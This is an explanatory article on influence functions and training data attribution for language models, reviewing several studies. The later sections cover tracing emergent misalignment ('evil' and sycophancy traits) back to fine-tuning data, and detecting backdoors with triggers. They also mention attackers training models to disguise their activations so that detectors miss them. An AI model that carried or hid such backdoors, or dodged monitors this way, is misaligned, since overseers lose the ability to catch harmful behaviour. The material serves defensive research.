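The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. The reflexive agrees with the noun in "The boy hurt himself" but not in "The boy hurt herself". Negative polarity items such as "anymore" need a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is fine but "I'm playing anymore" isn't. The other two pairs were "There are few cars" against "There are all cars", and "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?", which is labelled a wh-island effect in the paper. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

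In the factual tests, the model had to supply one of two related names, such as the country whose capital is Warsaw, from up to 60 possible answers. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings of the question. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare.

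Here is how removing the data changed accuracy in the largest models, which trained on about 5 billion tokens:

| Property | Test items | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| "There" with quantifiers | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Wh-islands | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% |
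| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% |

For three of the four constructions, accuracy fell to about chance or below it. The fourth seems easy to learn from other sentences, or the filter may have missed some examples of it. Facts were much harder to remove. Answers about only 52 facts in the mixed corpus and 261 in Wikipedia went from right to wrong when the sentences about those facts were removed. Some answers even improved, apparently because deleting "Warsaw" removed a competing wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

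The comparison covered TrackStar, K-FAC and gradient similarity, which uses no curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property:

| Property | Items | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
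|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There" with quantifiers | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions. On facts, TrackStar was slightly ahead, but the best precision was only 35 per cent for the mixed corpus and 26 per cent for Wikipedia. Both figures are still far above chance, since the sentences about one fact were mixed with 5 million others.

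BM25 had a precision of 100 per cent on reflexive sentences, presumably because nearly any sentence containing "himself" is reflexive. It matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse everywhere else. It did worse on facts partly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searched for any sentence that mentions France.

The subtraction also requires an incorrect counterpart for each query and knowledge of which sentence is correct, and someone investigating an ordinary output usually has neither. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for wh-islands, facts and "there" sentences, but wasn't enough for polarity items and reflexives.

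Most of the highly ranked sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might support "The boy hurt himself", because both match a pronoun to the noun. For the Wikipedia model, 19 per cent of K-FAC's top-ten results for facts contained both names, and 66 per cent contained only one. About 22 per cent of the results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which looks like an artefact. Scaling gradients to unit length gives a single mention more weight in a very short text, so the correction that stopped long passages from dominating TrackStar's results seems to have raised the ranking of short ones.

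Precision doesn't quite measure accuracy, because the retraining shows that the removed sentences were necessary as a group but doesn't show that the others were irrelevant. The model trained without reflexive sentences failed even though it still had all the sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", so these weren't sufficient, but they might have helped. Testing that would require removing the top-ranked sentences and retraining again.

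Scale made less difference than the larger studies might suggest. The smallest models, with 68 million training tokens, had barely learned the reflexives, and removing the relevant sentences slightly raised their accuracy, from 58.1 to 61.7 per cent. With 1.3 billion tokens, removal cut accuracy from 74.7 to 30.5 per cent. Precision for reflexives was higher in the models with less training data, where the top sentences were more often direct examples. Precision changed only modestly for the other constructions. The largest model had about 356 million parameters, so these results do not test the abstraction that Grosse and colleagues describe at 52 billion. Each model was also trained from a single seed.

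In a side result, Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC scores from compressed query gradients, the approach Grosse and colleagues used, with scores from random projections. On a small set of 16 query pairs per construction, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the construction. Precision differed by at most 6 percentage points, so two implementations can produce quite different rankings and still perform about equally well on the same test.

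### Reasons for doubt

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the broadest criticism in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They tested influence functions on several tasks with large language models and found poor performance in most settings. They give three reasons: approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product introduces unavoidable errors at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

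The first two problems are serious but may be solvable. ASTRA reduced the approximation error for GPT-2 and smaller networks, and MAGIC, which doesn't require convergence, worked well for fine-tuning Gemma-2B. But both take more compute per query, and it is unclear whether an approximation that takes little compute can do as well for a large model.

The third reason is harder to address with better algorithms. The influence formula uses the gradient ∇φ to relate parameters to behaviour, but φ is usually the loss on one particular completion. Someone who wants to know why a model gives dangerous advice doesn't care about the exact wording of one answer. The loss on that wording could change a lot while the advice stays just as dangerous, or hardly change while the model learns to give similar advice in other words. Even a perfect estimate of the effect on the loss would then not measure the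 effect on the behaviour. One remedy is to choose a φ that measures the behaviour more directly.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour to fine-tuning data

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) try this remedy on a problem called emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, the model sometimes behaves badly on unrelated questions too. Kowal and colleagues wanted to find the examples responsible.

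Their method uses a direction v in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes for an input. Researchers can find such directions for traits like "evil" or sycophancy. The behaviour φ is then the activation along that direction, v·a(x), where a(x) is the layer's activation on a test input x. Everything else in the influence formula stays the same:

score of example i = ∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

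They also derive two shortcuts by dropping terms from this formula. First replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, then do the same with the matrix that relates the test input to the training example. What remains is v multiplied by the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. This gradient roughly reflects how the activations for the training response differ from those for the response the model would have given anyway. The result is the projection difference:

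v·a(training response) − v·a(model's own response)

The other shortcut, the vector filter, uses only the training response's activation, without subtracting that of the model's own response. Suppose one training response has an activation of 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own response to the same prompt has 2.8. For another example, the two values are 1.5 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks it lower, at 0.2 against 1.5, because training on it would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

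Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

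Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Fine-tuning on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model more evil than fine-tuning on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and the selected examples gave around ten times that. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts were competitive when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics mistakes, which don't look evil on the surface.

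One example shows why the choice of φ matters. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to clusters of training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The results differ because the loss depends on every word in the answer, including those about identity checks, whereas the activation along v depends mainly on the trait.

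The times for scoring 1,000 examples were:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

These figures leave out the work of approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, 2 to 3 per cent of them toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter, the crudest method, did best on this data. Training on only the 5 per cent it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

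This is some of the best evidence that attribution can be useful with language models, since it comes from retraining models and not from reading the top results. It covers fine-tuning datasets small enough to score in full, and someone had to know in advance which trait to look for. The evil scores on the OpenAssistant data were also low throughout, at most 2.3 out of 100. The experiments compare attribution methods only with one another, but a developer would also want to know whether asking a language model to read each example and flag the bad ones works just as well.

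### Detecting unusual behaviour without the training data

Influence scores can also compare two inputs when neither is in the training set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses them to detect backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a checkerboard pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the output an attacker chose. The defender has the model and a small set of trusted inputs on which it behaves normally, but not the training data. The defender uses influence scores to test whether any of the trusted inputs can account for what the model does on a new one.

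The procedure avoids computing the Hessian:

1. Start from the trained parameters and keep training with added noise, held close to the starting point. Save the parameters at many moments along the way.
2. For each saved version, record the loss on every trusted input.
3. Record the loss on the new input too, using the model's original prediction as the label.
4. Correlate the losses on the new input with those on the trusted inputs, and average. A low value signals an anomaly.

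Suppose that over four saved versions of a model, the loss on a trusted picture of a plane is 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. On a new, ordinary picture of a plane, the loss is 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, which has a correlation of 1 with the loss on the trusted picture. On a picture with the trigger, it is 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, which has a correlation of 0. The parameter changes that affect how the model recognises planes don't affect its response to the trigger.

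This is an influence function in another form. For small changes, the covariance between the two losses is approximately ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z′), where z and z′ are the two inputs, H is the Hessian on the trusted data, and β and γ are settings of the sampler. The constant γ acts as damping. Keenan and colleagues argue that a well-hidden backdoor must lie in directions where the curvature given by H is close to zero, because otherwise it would noticeably interfere with the model's normal predictions. Gradients from normal inputs lie mostly in high-curvature directions, so they barely overlap with the backdoor's directions.

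The method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence for image classifiers, across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. For language models, it separated triggered from normal inputs with an area under the curve of at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor. It also worked when an attacker had trained the model to disguise its activations, a tactic that defeats detectors that look directly for unusual activations.

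Backdoors are a convenient test because researchers know exactly which inputs have the trigger. Keenan and colleagues hope the method will also catch unwanted mechanisms that nobody planted, but so far they have only preliminary results beyond backdoors, in which it flags images altered to fool the classifier and images unlike the training data. Flagging unfamiliar inputs would be a nuisance in practice, because such an input can be harmless, and a low correlation with the trusted set doesn't show whether it is. The method's usefulness for language models would depend largely on how well a small trusted set covers what the model normally does.
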